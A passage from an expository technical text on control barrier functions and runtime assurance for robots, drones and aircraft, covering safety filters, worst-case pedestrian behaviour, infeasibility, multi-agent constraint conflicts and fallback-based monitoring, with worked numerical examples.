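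Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, and in a corridor it would forbid the robot from ever moving closer to anyone. Their condition also helps if the robot ends up outside the set. h is negative there, so −αh is positive and the robot has to increase h until it is back inside.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Many actions may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives, it solves

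minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the permitted u, subject to ∇h·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh.

The planner's command is u_nom, and the left-hand side of the constraint is ḣ, written out for a robot whose motion obeys ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u. Because u enters this equation linearly, the problem is a quadratic program if the actuator limits are linear too. Such a program minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints, and computers solve it quickly. Ames and colleagues mention a walking robot and small-scale cars that ran controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second.

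Suppose the delivery robot is crossing an open lobby and can set its velocity directly. A person stands ahead of it, and the planner commands 2 m/s at 45° to the line between them, which is 1.41 m/s towards the person and 1.41 m/s sideways. If the condition allows at most 0.5 m/s towards the person, the filter cuts that component to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways component unchanged, so the robot veers round the person without being instructed to.

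The filter checks only the present instant, which can leave the robot stuck. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of two cars approaching a crossing. With a standard CBF, both cars braked to a stop and neither got through. With a CBF based on the cars' predicted paths, one car slowed, the other sped up and both passed. That version took about 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1 for the standard filter and 400 for a planner that optimised whole trajectories. However, a single controller drove both cars, so the simulation does not show what happens when one driver ignores that controller.

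### Subtracting what a person might do

In the corridor, let h be the gap between the robot and a person, minus 1 m. The robot drives towards the person at speed u, and the person approaches at speed d, so

ḣ = −u − d.

The robot doesn't know d, but under the behaviour assumption it is at most 1.5 m/s. The designer puts this worst case into the condition, which becomes −u − 1.5 ≥ −αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot's forward speed must satisfy

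u ≤ h − 1.5.

At h = 4 the robot may advance at 2.5 m/s. At h = 1.5 it must stand still, and at h = 1 it must back away at 0.5 m/s. The robot keeps to these speeds even if the person is standing still, because it has to choose u before it knows d.

Garg and colleagues give a general version for any disturbance of limited size. They subtract the product of the largest possible disturbance and the steepest slope of h. This is exact for a person who walks straight at the robot but too cautious for someone who can only cross its path. Garg and colleagues note that a designer who knows more about the disturbance can subtract less.

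If someone exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee weakens gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system then stays within a somewhat larger set. Suppose the person runs at 2 m/s instead of 1.5, and the robot can retreat as fast as the filter requires. When the filter's constraint holds with equality, ḣ = −h − 0.5, so h levels off at −0.5. The robot loses half its 1 m margin but never touches the runner. With α = 5 per second, it would lose only 10 cm.

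### When no permitted action is left

Now suppose the robot can retreat at no more than 1 m/s. Once h falls below 0.5, the condition requires a faster retreat, so no permitted action satisfies it and the quadratic program has no solution.

A person who keeps chasing the robot can cause this. If h starts at 4 and the robot drives forward as fast as the filter allows, h falls to 0.5 in about 2.1 seconds. The robot then retreats at full speed, but the person gains half a metre on it every second and is within the 1 m margin one second later.

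Changing α only changes the value of h at which the program fails. With α = 10 per second, the program has a solution until h falls to 0.05, but with α = 0.1 it fails at h = 5. At h = 0 the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.5 m/s, whatever α is. The differential game led to the same conclusion, since no gap is safe forever from a faster pursuer. The designer again has to change the robot, the assumed limit or the promise.

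The function h = gap − 1 m was therefore only a candidate. It becomes a CBF once the designer has shown that, at every state in the safe set, at least one action within the actuator limits satisfies the condition against the worst behaviour allowed. Definitions in the literature differ on whether to include actuator limits. In *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Alan and De Schutter (2025) restrict u to inputs the actuators can deliver. In *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Zinage and Bakolas (2025) allow all inputs, and warn that even a known CBF in this sense may leave no usable action once the actuators have limits. A reader who sees "h is a CBF" should check which definition the proof uses. Zinage and Bakolas add that slack variables, which let the controller violate a constraint for a penalty, keep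 the program solvable but remove the guarantee.

In cruise control, a sensible candidate for h can easily fail. Ames and colleagues required a car to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so h = D − 1.8v for a gap D and speed v. This works if braking is unlimited, but if braking is limited to a quarter of gravity, or 2.45 m/s², the largest ḣ the car can achieve is 4.4 m/s minus its closing speed. At h = 0, a car closing at more than 4.4 m/s can't satisfy the condition, even if the car in front holds its speed.

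Garg and colleagues simulated this case with a lead car that held a constant speed. Under the standard filter, the following car reached its braking limit after 5.9 seconds and then left the safe set. They then built an "input-constrained" CBF, under which the car braked from 2.9 seconds on and stayed safe.

The construction starts with b₀ = h and computes

b₁ = min over permitted u of [ḃ₀ + α₀(b₀)].

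Where b₁ is non-negative, even the least helpful permitted action satisfies the condition for b₀. The designer computes b₂ from b₁ in the same way and can continue for as many steps as needed. The smaller safe set consists of the states where all these functions are non-negative. If, in every state in that set, some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition for the last function, the filter can keep the car in the set. For the cruise-control example, Garg and colleagues checked this requirement only approximately, by numerical optimisation. They call the general problem of verifying a candidate "challenging and rather underdeveloped".

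### When the controller sets acceleration

The corridor example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real motor sets the acceleration a, which does not appear in ḣ, so the controller can't affect whether the barrier condition holds at a given moment.

A higher-order CBF solves this by applying the condition twice. The designer defines

ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁h

and requires ψ̇₁ ≥ −α₂ψ₁. If h and ψ₁ both start non-negative, both stay that way. When a robot drives at speed s towards a wall at distance z, h is z and ψ₁ is α₁z − s. The first stage therefore limits the speed to α₁z, and the second limits the acceleration to

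a ≤ α₂(α₁z − s) − α₁s.

If a person is approaching instead, the designer has to subtract the person's worst case at both stages.

The choice of α₁ and α₂ can leave the program without a solution even when the robot has room to stop. Suppose α₁ is 1 per second and the robot can brake at 2 m/s². At 3 m/s and 3 m from the wall, ψ₁ is zero and the condition requires braking at 3 m/s², so the program has no solution, although the robot could stop in 2.25 m. Raising α₂ doesn't help here because it multiplies ψ₁, which is zero. Lowering α₁ to ⅔ per second makes the filter feasible at all speeds up to 3 m/s, but the robot must then have 4.5 m clear at that speed, twice its braking distance.

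Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to find such problems before the robot runs. For linear dynamics, linear constraints and certain arrangements of the constraints and actuator limits, they describe exactly the states in which the filter has a solution. A linear program then finds the smallest final constants (α₂ in the example) that make the filter feasible throughout a chosen region, or shows that none exist. In some cases the designer can replace the quadratic program with a formula that clips the command to a range. The paper's dynamics omit outside disturbances, so the test would need a worst-case term before it could account for people.

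A curved function can avoid the waste of the constant α₁. Garg and colleagues derive one from the available braking. For constant braking b it reduces to √(2bz), so the first stage becomes s ≤ √(2bz). This is the familiar rule that the distance z to the wall must be at least s²/2b. Ames and colleagues used the same idea to keep a car in its lane. Their function is the distance to the edge of the lane minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting sideways.

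### Functions built from a backup manoeuvre

The braking rule suggests a general way to find a valid CBF. The designer chooses a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the smallest safety margin the robot would have if it switched to that policy now. If that margin is non-negative, the robot has at least one safe way to continue.

For the delivery robot, assume that every person walks straight towards it at V while it brakes at b from speed s. The smallest gap occurs as the robot stops, so the function is

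h = z − s²/2b − Vs/b,

where z is the present gap. Mitsch and colleagues used the condition h ≥ 0 in their proof of passive safety. As a CBF it limits the acceleration to

a ≤ b(αh/(s + V) − 1).

When h is zero or more, the right-hand side is never below −b, so full braking is always a permitted action. The candidate is therefore valid under the actuator limits for any α. With V = 1.5 m/s, b = 2 m/s², α = 1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the robot may hold its speed when the gap is 3.5 m. It must brake at 1 m/s² when the gap is 2.25 m, and at the full 2 m/s² when the gap is 1 m. Once the robot is at rest, the filter stops enforcing the condition because, under passive safety, people may walk up to a stationary robot.

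More complicated robots have no such formula, so a computer has to simulate the backup policy from the current state. The function is then the smallest value of h at any checked time along the simulated path, combined with a test of whether the path ends in a small set known to be safe. The minimum of several smooth functions has kinks where a different one becomes the smallest, and its gradient does not exist at those kinks.

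Alan and De Schutter replace the minimum of the N values h₁ to h_N with a smooth version,

−(1/θ) log(e^(−θh₁) + … + e^(−θh_N)).

This is at most (log N)/θ below the true minimum and never above it. If the computer checks a two-second manoeuvre every 0.1 seconds, N is 21, and with θ = 30 per metre the smooth value is at most 10 cm too low. Alan and De Schutter prove that for a bounded safe set, the smooth function is a valid CBF if θ is large enough and the backup policy always pushes the robot inwards from the boundary. The designer can establish this in advance instead of checking feasibility while the robot runs. But the dynamics in their proof contain no outside input either, so to cover people, the designer has to include people's worst-case movement in every simulated path, as the braking function does.

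Reachability gives the valid barrier function with the largest safe set. Hirsch and colleagues note recent work that connects reachability with CBFs. The function is the value of the differential game over unlimited time, which already accounts for the actuator limits and the worst behaviour of others. Wherever this value is positive and smooth, the robot has an action that keeps the value from decreasing, so the value satisfies the barrier condition for any α. Computing it exactly is practical only for systems with a few variables. A backup policy gives a smaller safe set but needs only one or a few simulated paths per decision.

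### Between one command and the next

The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer calculates a command and holds it for an interval T before calculating another. Suppose that the robot can retreat as fast as necessary, α is 5 per second and T is 0.3 seconds. At h = 0.6 the filter allows the robot to advance at 1.5 m/s. Over the next 0.3 seconds the robot and the person each cover 0.45 m, and h falls to −0.3, which violates the constraint even though the command satisfied the barrier condition when the computer chose it.

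In this example the gap shrinks by at most αhT during the interval, so the robot is safe if αT ≤ 1, which can be achieved by shortening the interval or reducing α. In most systems the effect of a command changes as the robot moves, so the designer has to add a margin to the condition. Garg and colleagues give one that grows with the interval, the speed at which the state can change, and the sensitivity of the condition to such changes. They warn that the margin is conservative and that a large one may require more than the actuators can deliver, so the designer has to check feasibility again with the margin included.

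Delay has a similar effect. If a command takes 0.2 seconds to act and the robot is moving at 2 m/s, h can drop from 4 to 3.3 before the command takes effect, so the robot may command only 1.8 m/s instead of 2.5. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) handles held commands, uncertain measurements and delays together, and tests the result in a detailed simulation of a Segway.

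Measurement errors can cause a safety filter to fail even if it is correct in theory. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment with a quadrotor whose planned figure-of-eight path crossed a physical barrier. With a standard CBF filter, the quadrotor slowed down as it approached the barrier but still crashed. When each command was required to be safe for every state consistent with the measurements, the quadrotor stayed clear of the barrier.

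### Other robots that misbehave

Warehouses often contain several robots, some of which may be faulty or under an attacker's control. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, March 2026) presents a theorem for this case.

The theorem uses a matrix H in place of the single number h. The constraint is that H is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. For example, H could be a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the robot's margins to two machines. Its eigenvalues are those two margins, so the constraint requires both to be nonnegative. Matrices can also express requirements such as "at least three of these five conditions must hold".

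Usevitch makes these assumptions:

- Every agent's dynamics are known, and its inputs lie within known bounds.
- All agents update their inputs at the same moments and hold them in between.
- The well-behaved agents know the complete state at each update.
- The dynamics, H and the terms of the barrier condition have known bounds on their size or on how fast they vary.
- Each misbehaving agent applies the input that does most to reduce H.

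The condition, with c in the role of α and I for the identity matrix, is that

Ḣ + cH − δI

must be positive semidefinite at every update. Ḣ includes the misbehaving agents' worst inputs, and δ is the margin for the time between updates. The theorem states that if the well-behaved agents have permitted inputs that satisfy this condition at every state in a region containing the safe set, then any controller that chooses such inputs keeps the system safe for ever. In the proof, Usevitch shows that Ḣ + cH cannot change by more than δ before the next update, so its smallest eigenvalue stays non-negative. A further theorem covers inputs that act only through higher derivatives, such as acceleration.

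Feasibility is a premise of the theorem, so the designer still has to prove it, and δ makes that harder. In the corridor, with c = 1 per second, updates every 0.1 seconds and top speeds of 2.5 m/s for the robot and 1.5 m/s for the person, Usevitch's formula gives δ = 0.41 m/s. The theorem then applies only if the robot can retreat at 1.91 m/s. The direct calculation above shows that 1.5 m/s is enough, because αT is only 0.1.

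Another difficulty is that the worst input, defined as the one that does most to reduce H, may not exist. If a faulty machine stands between two robots, moving left reduces one margin and increases the other, and moving right does the opposite. Neither resulting matrix is smaller in the ordering that the theorem uses. This problem does not arise with a single margin, and the worst-case term then covers every milder input as well.

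Usevitch reports no simulations or experiments and leaves use on robots for future work. A warehouse designer could treat every uncontrolled machine as misbehaving and use the theorem as a proof outline. The theorem is harder to apply to people because they can change direction between the robot's updates.

### What a neural CBF certifies

When engineers can't write down a suitable h, they can train a neural network to act as one. Training typically penalises the network for positive values at states known to be unsafe and for sampled states where no action satisfies the barrier condition. The filter then uses the network's output and gradient in the quadratic program, as it would with any other h.

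A low penalty at the end of training shows that most of the sampled states satisfy the condition. Turning the network into a certificate requires a proof that every state where its output is non-negative satisfies the real constraint and has a permitted action that satisfies the condition against the worst behaviour of other agents.

One way to prove the second is to check a grid of states and bound how much the slack can change between them. Define the slack at a state as the best achievable ḣ + αh under the worst behaviour of others. Suppose the slack changes by at most 4 m/s per metre and the grid points along a line are 10 cm apart. Every state on the line is then within 5 cm of a grid point, so a slack of at least 0.2 m/s at every grid point proves the condition everywhere between them. As with the differential game, the grid becomes too large after a few state variables, so researchers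 use automated verifiers instead. Clement and colleagues met this standard, but only for a car with no other agents around it.

Garg and colleagues point out that the learning methods they survey work only offline. A certificate therefore covers the robot, the limits on people and the control interval that the designer assumed during verification. If the robot later carries a heavier load and brakes less sharply, the designer has to verify the network again.

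Training also cannot create a safe set where none exists, such as when a pursuer is faster than the robot. A network may still reduce collisions with ordinary pedestrians, but that benefit is statistical and must be measured statistically.

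## Keeping several constraints at once

Most of the filters described so far keep the robot clear of one person. In a busy corridor, the robot has a separate constraint for each person nearby, and it may be able to satisfy any one constraint but not all of them at once.

### A robot between two people

Suppose the robot is in the endless corridor again and can move at up to 1 m/s in either direction, while people walk at no more than 0.8 m/s. It can stay clear of any one person forever by backing away. Now one person approaches from each side at full speed, both starting 5 m away. They touch the robot at 0.6 m, so the margins h₁ and h₂ both start at 4.4 m. If u is the robot's speed away from person 1, and therefore towards person 2, then

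ḣ₁ = u − 0.8 and ḣ₂ = −u − 0.8.

Together the margins shrink at 1.6 m/s whatever the robot does, so one of them reaches zero within 5.5 seconds.

A safety filter with a separate barrier condition for each person gives no early warning of this. With α = 1 per second, the conditions are

u ≥ 0.8 − h₁ and u ≤ h₂ − 0.8.

Some speed satisfies both constraints until the margins add up to less than 1.6 m, which happens after 4.5 seconds. Once only 0.5 m is left on each side, the robot would have to move at 0.3 m/s towards person 1 and person 2 at the same time, which is impossible. During the first 4.5 seconds the quadratic program had a solution at every step, even though the people could force a collision from the start.

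A robot is in a leaky corner when its state belongs to every pairwise safe set but it cannot keep satisfying all the constraints together. An action that satisfies them all may exist for a while, but eventually none does. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes finding leaky corners as an open problem, unless the designer repeats the whole reachability calculation with every constraint included.

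The two conditions in the corridor contradict each other at any speed, so a stronger motor would not help. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls this conflict internal incompatibility and finds that it becomes more likely as more drones share a dense airspace.

Cooperation does not always help either. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that three robots can have a positive margin for every pair and still be unable to avoid a collision, however they move. Calculating each margin as if the robots had only a fraction θ of their real acceleration a does not solve the problem for long rows of robots. If m robots in a row have used up their margins, each neighbouring pair must separate with a relative acceleration of at least 2θa, so the two end robots need a relative acceleration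 of at least 2(m − 1)θa. They can produce only 2a, so the method fails when m is greater than 1 + 1/θ. The shortest row for which it fails has 4 robots if θ is a half and 12 if θ is a tenth.

Constraints conflict only when they require different actions. Passive safety constraints don't conflict, because full braking satisfies them for every person at once, wherever they stand, so a robot between two people can simply stop. The pairwise rules in RSS are also meant to be satisfiable together. The problem is harder if the robot must keep its distance from people or, like an aeroplane, cannot stop.

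### Training aircraft to avoid crowding

The collision-avoidance systems on today's airliners assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and air traffic management normally keeps it that way. Choi and colleagues wanted air taxis and drones to limit conflicts to two aircraft without central control. Their method, Layered Safe MARL, adds a safety filter to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in simulation.

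They first solve two versions of the reachability problem for a pair of aircraft. In the cooperative version, both aircraft try to maximize the smallest distance between them. The worst-case version is the differential game described earlier. For air taxis, the problem has five variables, and a graphics processor solved the cooperative version in under an hour.

Filters that keep two aircraft safely apart can fail when there are three. In one simulation, two air taxis start near the edge of their pairwise safe set, and their filters keep them apart. When a third joins, every pair is still inside its safe set, but the aircraft then come closer than the required separation even though all three try to avoid it.

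Choi and colleagues then prove that one aircraft avoids such conflicts if it can avoid each neighbour when that neighbour cooperates, and if at most one neighbour is close enough to force a violation by behaving as badly as possible. The aircraft can then coordinate with that neighbour while the others stay away from the pair. They use the worst-case solution to calculate a conflict range, beyond which no neighbour can force a violation. For their small drones, the required separation is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m.

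The method has three layers:

1. A learned policy proposes an action that takes the aircraft towards its next waypoint. During training, the policy incurs a penalty if more than one neighbour is inside the conflict range and approaching. A single neighbour costs nothing.
2. A selection step finds the neighbour with the smallest safety margin, which is the pair that most urgently needs correcting.
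3. A safety filter changes the proposed action to satisfy the barrier condition for that pair. In the cooperative version, both aircraft solve the same program for both actions, and each carries out its own part. A worst-case version exists for neighbours that don't cooperate.

Enforcing strict safety from the start would stop the policy from exploring, so the first half of training uses neither the filter nor the penalty. The required separation then grows from zero to its full value.

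In simulation, Choi and colleagues trained three methods with four drones and tested them with eight. With their own method, no drones came closer than the required separation in 25 runs. Drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with a learned barrier function, and in 8.8% with a standard hand-designed function. In a test where three real drones had to pass through two shared waypoints, their method took 12.95 seconds. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and that drone had to go around again.

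The penalty needs careful design. In simulations with six drones, penalizing every intervention by the filter reduced crowding to 6.9% of the data, compared with 15.1% for the proposed penalty. But the drones then reached an average of only 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42 under the proposed penalty.

The air-taxi tests simulated peak traffic around San Francisco Bay. Aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart and could not fly slower than 60 knots. Eight aircraft merged into a single corridor in one test, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the other.

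| Test | Training | Mean travel time | Data with aircraft too close | Data with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
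| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was fastest in both tests, but it did not keep the separation at every moment in either one. In the crossing test, it was hardly safer than the policy trained without regard for safety. The method is useful because it makes conflicts less frequent, but it does not provide a hard guarantee.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their formal guarantee covers only pairs, and even when the condition for one aircraft holds, its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another. The method also works only in two dimensions so far. The real drones got their positions from a motion-capture system instead of their own sensors, and the experiments did not examine limited communication range. The proof also relies on other agents staying away from the pair, which would be a problem for a delivery robot because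 people in a corridor have no duty to do so.

### Dividing the duty to avoid

The barrier condition for two robots limits how fast the gap between them may shrink, but does not determine which robot must slow down. If the gap may shrink at up to αh, the designer can limit robot i's contribution to wᵢαh and robot j's to wⱼαh, with wᵢ + wⱼ = 1. With a margin of h = 2 m, α = 1 per second and equal shares, each robot may move toward the other at up to 1 m/s.

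*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) gives three ways to divide the duty according to the robots' acceleration limits, and *Decentralized Safe Path Following for Multiple Quadrotors on Intersecting Paths* (2026) uses such weights for drones. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) describes equal shares as the standard choice and proves that any non-negative shares that add up to one preserve the barrier condition, provided every robot meets its own share. Each robot can check whether it can meet its share from its own constraints and actuator limits. Choosing the shares well makes it more likely that every robot has a permitted action, without weakening the condition they must satisfy together.

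The proviso fails when one of the robots is replaced by a person. Let h again be the gap minus 1 m, and suppose someone walks at the robot at 1.5 m/s when h is 2 m. The robot does its half by limiting its forward speed to h/2. Even so, h reaches zero after 1.0 seconds, and the person touches the robot after 1.8 seconds, when the robot is backing away at only 0.5 m/s. The worst-case filter described earlier would have kept h positive if the robot could retreat at up to 1.5 m/s.

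#### Auctions

In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2025) make one robot in each pair fully responsible for enforcing the pair's safety constraint. The constraint becomes active only when the two robots are close and moving closer together. Each robot then calculates how much it would have to change its planned acceleration to satisfy the constraint, and sends the square of that change to its neighbours as a bid. The bid is infinite if the change exceeds the robot's limits. The lower bidder enforces the constraint unless it is already responsible for as many constraints as it is allowed. If both bids are infinite, both robots enforce the constraint until one can do so alone.

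This leaves each robot with fewer constraints. When three robots are all close to one another, each can be responsible for one neighbour instead of two. But no auction can prevent a collision once robots are in a leaky corner, where every possible movement leads to one.

Each robot must also assume something about its neighbour's acceleration, which appears in the constraint. If the robots can communicate, each assumes that the other accelerates away equally hard. If they can't, each assumes that the other holds its velocity. The assumption for communicating robots fits poorly with the auction, because the losing bidder no longer has to enforce the constraint. If the loser holds its velocity while the winner assumes it is accelerating away, the pair gets only half the relative acceleration it needs. Autenrieb and Spiller report that 3, 8 and 20 simulated robots stayed safe in a 6 m square,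 but they do not compare the auction with equal shares.

#### Compensating for uncontrolled agents

In Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, the controlled robots take over the duty of agents that nobody controls, such as pedestrians. A single function h may depend on the states of many agents, and no robot sees them all. Each robot therefore estimates the missing states by exchanging information with its neighbours, and calculates its own version of the function,

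ĥᵢ = h(estimated states) − ϑᵢ.

The robot continually adjusts the correction ϑᵢ to keep ĥᵢ below the true h by no more than a chosen, shrinking bound. If even one robot keeps its ĥᵢ at or above zero, the true h is positive.

The proof assumes that the communication network is connected and that each uncontrolled agent can be observed by at least one robot. Every robot must know the formula for h and its current value, and the system must start in a safe state. All agents must move under equations of the same form, and the effect of their inputs must be bounded, though the bound can be unknown. For a pedestrian, these assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the pedestrian will do half the work of avoiding a collision.

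The proof requires the quadratic program to always have a solution, but the program doesn't include actuator limits, so it may require the robot to retreat faster than it can. Peng and colleagues did limit the robots' speeds in their simulation, where three controlled robots stayed safe around one uncontrolled robot, but the theorem doesn't cover those limits.

Each simulated robot also merged its constraints into a single smooth function. Merging them would not help the robot between two people, because midway between them, moving toward one person reduces that margin as fast as it increases the other. The robot's speed therefore has no effect on the merged function, and once that function is small enough, the program has no solution.

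| Method | Main assumptions | What fails among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Both agents meet their half of the duty | A person has not agreed to do half |
| Auction of Autenrieb and Spiller | Robots exchange bids, and the neighbour accelerates away or holds its velocity | A person sends no bid and may turn towards the robot |
| Reconstructed CBFs of Peng and colleagues | The robots share information, observe every uncontrolled agent and can always make the required correction | A newcomer may be unseen or too fast, or may arrive when the state is already unsafe |

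In a warehouse with both robots and people, the designer can divide the duty among the robots. For each person, the robot should carry the whole duty and allow for the person's worst permitted behaviour. The constraints for different people can then conflict again, so the designer still needs an action, such as braking, that satisfies all of them.

### When agents join or leave

A proof for a fixed group does not cover the case where a new agent's arrival puts the group outside its safe set. In *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) allow a group of communicating robots to violate its constraints temporarily after its membership changes, and prove that the group recovers.

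Each robot has a function that is zero when the robot is safe and positive otherwise. One robot's function may rise if that helps another recover, but the total must fall. For instance, a car in a line may drive closer than permitted to the car ahead to make room for one arriving too fast from behind. At each step, the controller predicts the group's motion and finds the plan with the smallest total violation. A safety filter then changes the robots' original commands as little as possible while keeping violations within those in the plan.

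When a robot asks to join or leave, the protocol works as follows:

1. Recalculate the safety functions for the end of the prediction, at least for the robots that the change affects.
2. Solve the prediction problem once for the new group.
3. Check that the predicted final state lies in a region from which the group can recover.
4. Check that no robot's predicted violation exceeds the limit set for that robot.
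5. Accept the change if both checks succeed, and otherwise reject it.

The theorem guarantees that an accepted group converges to its safe set, but does not bound how long this takes. This is weaker than a hard constraint unless the designer leaves a margin for the violation. For example, if the required gap is 0.8 m and the largest permitted violation is 0.3 m, the gap may fall below 0.8 m for a time, but the cars always stay at least 0.5 m apart, so "never touch" is still a hard constraint.

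Ohnemus and colleagues tested the controller on miniature cars that had to keep between 0.8 and 1.4 m apart. A fourth car drove up fast behind a line of three and joined shortly before it would have hit the last one. The leader later pulled out, stopped, and rejoined at the back in the same way. Both times the cars broke their distance and speed limits for a while and then recovered without a collision. The researchers had switched off the joining protocol and admitted every car, so the experiment did not test it. They report that both checks would have succeeded, but the guarantee requires safety functions that respect the violation limits, and they had not designed theirs to do so.

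The proof also assumes an exact model of the robots' motion. The method does not yet handle constraints that directly link the states of several robots. The line of cars avoids this problem because each car's state includes its gap to the car in front.

A robot is still there after its request is rejected, so a car should ask to join while it still has room to stop by itself. The protocol doesn't cover a person who steps out of a doorway, because that person never makes a request. As with passive safety, the robot must already have slowed down near the doorway.

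Constraints can also become harder to satisfy when a robot drops out of coordination. If it stops communicating and stays where it is, its neighbours can no longer rely on it to do its share in satisfying the constraints, and must treat it as an uncontrolled agent. When a person leaves the corridor, by contrast, one constraint disappears and the rest become no harder to satisfy.

### Where a compositional theorem needs everyone

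*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a compositional safety theorem, meaning that the safety of a whole group of robots follows from proofs about its members. Each robot has two layers of control. A learned policy gives the robot a nearby target, and a fixed controller moves it towards that target without breaking its constraints.

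Each of robot i's safety constraints has the form h ≤ 0. For each constraint, the controller adds a positive slack variable μ and is designed to keep c = h + μ at zero. If c is zero, h equals −μ and is therefore negative. The proof has four steps.

1. Write the rate of change of c as a part that robot i controls plus a part that it doesn't. The uncontrolled part includes the velocities of all its neighbours, which the robot can observe.
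2. Choose the robot's input so that it cancels the uncontrolled part exactly and pushes any error in c back to zero.
3. Since c starts at zero, it stays there, and robot i satisfies all its own constraints.
4. Every pair of robots appears in the constraints of both. Since every agent satisfies its local constraints, no pair collides.

The last step assumes that everyone complies, although each pair needs only one of its members to succeed. A robot that alone enforces the constraint it shares with a stranger is still not guaranteed to be safe, because the formula for the safe distance also assumes cooperation. It adds a braking margin of v²/2a, where v is the closing speed, and for two robots it sets a to twice what one robot can achieve. If v is 2 m/s and each robot can brake at 1 m/s², the margin is 1 m. A robot facing someone who keeps walking has to do all the braking itself and needs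 2 m.

The other gap is that the cancellation works only if the robot has a feasible input and its active constraints are independent. A robot moving in two dimensions can therefore have at most two constraints active at once. If those two belong to people on opposite sides of the robot, they are not independent, because both restrict movement along the same line. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the conflict in the corridor example instead of resolving it.

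In six simulated environments, between 98.6% and 99.9% of the robots stayed safe for a whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to time steps, estimation errors, limiting each robot to its three nearest neighbours, and moments with too many active constraints. The learned layer mainly helped the robots reach their goals. In one drone environment, 99.6% stayed safe without it, but only 43% also reached their goals, compared with 94% when the learned policy chose their targets.

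## Monitoring at run time and keeping a fallback ready

Putting a trusted controller beneath a learned policy, as the last design does, is a form of runtime assurance. An untrusted planner proposes actions. It may be a neural network, a person or any program too complicated to verify. A monitor checks each proposal, and a trusted fallback, such as braking to a stop, takes over when a proposal fails the check. The designer has to verify only the monitor and the fallback.

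*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a rescue in which a pilot had the role of the untrusted planner. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A robot among people has a harder task, because the people it must avoid are moving.

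The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes two families of runtime assurance. In the simplex design, the monitor switches control entirely from the planner to the fallback. The other family adjusts the planner's command as little as possible, as the CBF filters do. In both, the designer can replace the planner without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the planner. A robot with a poor planner would spend much of its time carrying out fallbacks.

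### One control cycle

The switch has to happen while the fallback still works, so the monitor must look ahead. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out a cycle for cars that also suits the delivery robot:

1. While the robot carries out its current verified plan, the planner proposes a new one.
2. The monitor keeps the first part of the proposal and attaches a fallback to the end of it.
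3. It checks the combination against everything that others may do under the behaviour assumptions. It also checks that the fallback ends in a state that the robot can keep safely for ever, such as standing still in a permitted place.
4. If the combination passes, it becomes the new verified plan. Otherwise the robot continues with the old plan, including the old fallback.

In the passive-safety example, the robot travels at 1 m/s and runs one cycle every 0.1 seconds. The planner proposes holding that speed, which requires 1.55 m of clear distance. The nearest person is 1.8 m away, so the monitor accepts the proposal. If the person then comes straight at the robot at full speed, only 1.5 m is left one cycle later, and the monitor rejects the next proposal. The robot carries out the fallback it already has, which is to brake at once. This needs 1.25 m, so the robot stops with at least 0.25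 m to spare.

The proof is by induction. At the start the robot is at rest, and its fallback is to stay there. If it has a verified fallback in one cycle, it also has one in the next, because it either accepts a plan that comes with a new fallback or keeps the old one. The old fallback is still valid a cycle later because the monitor checked it against every permitted movement, including whatever people have done since. A fallback checked only against the most likely movements could become invalid if someone made a less likely one.

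The monitor can sometimes fail to find a fallback or to finish its calculation, and the robot then treats the proposed plan as rejected. But the monitor must never accept an unsafe plan, so it has to err on the side of caution.

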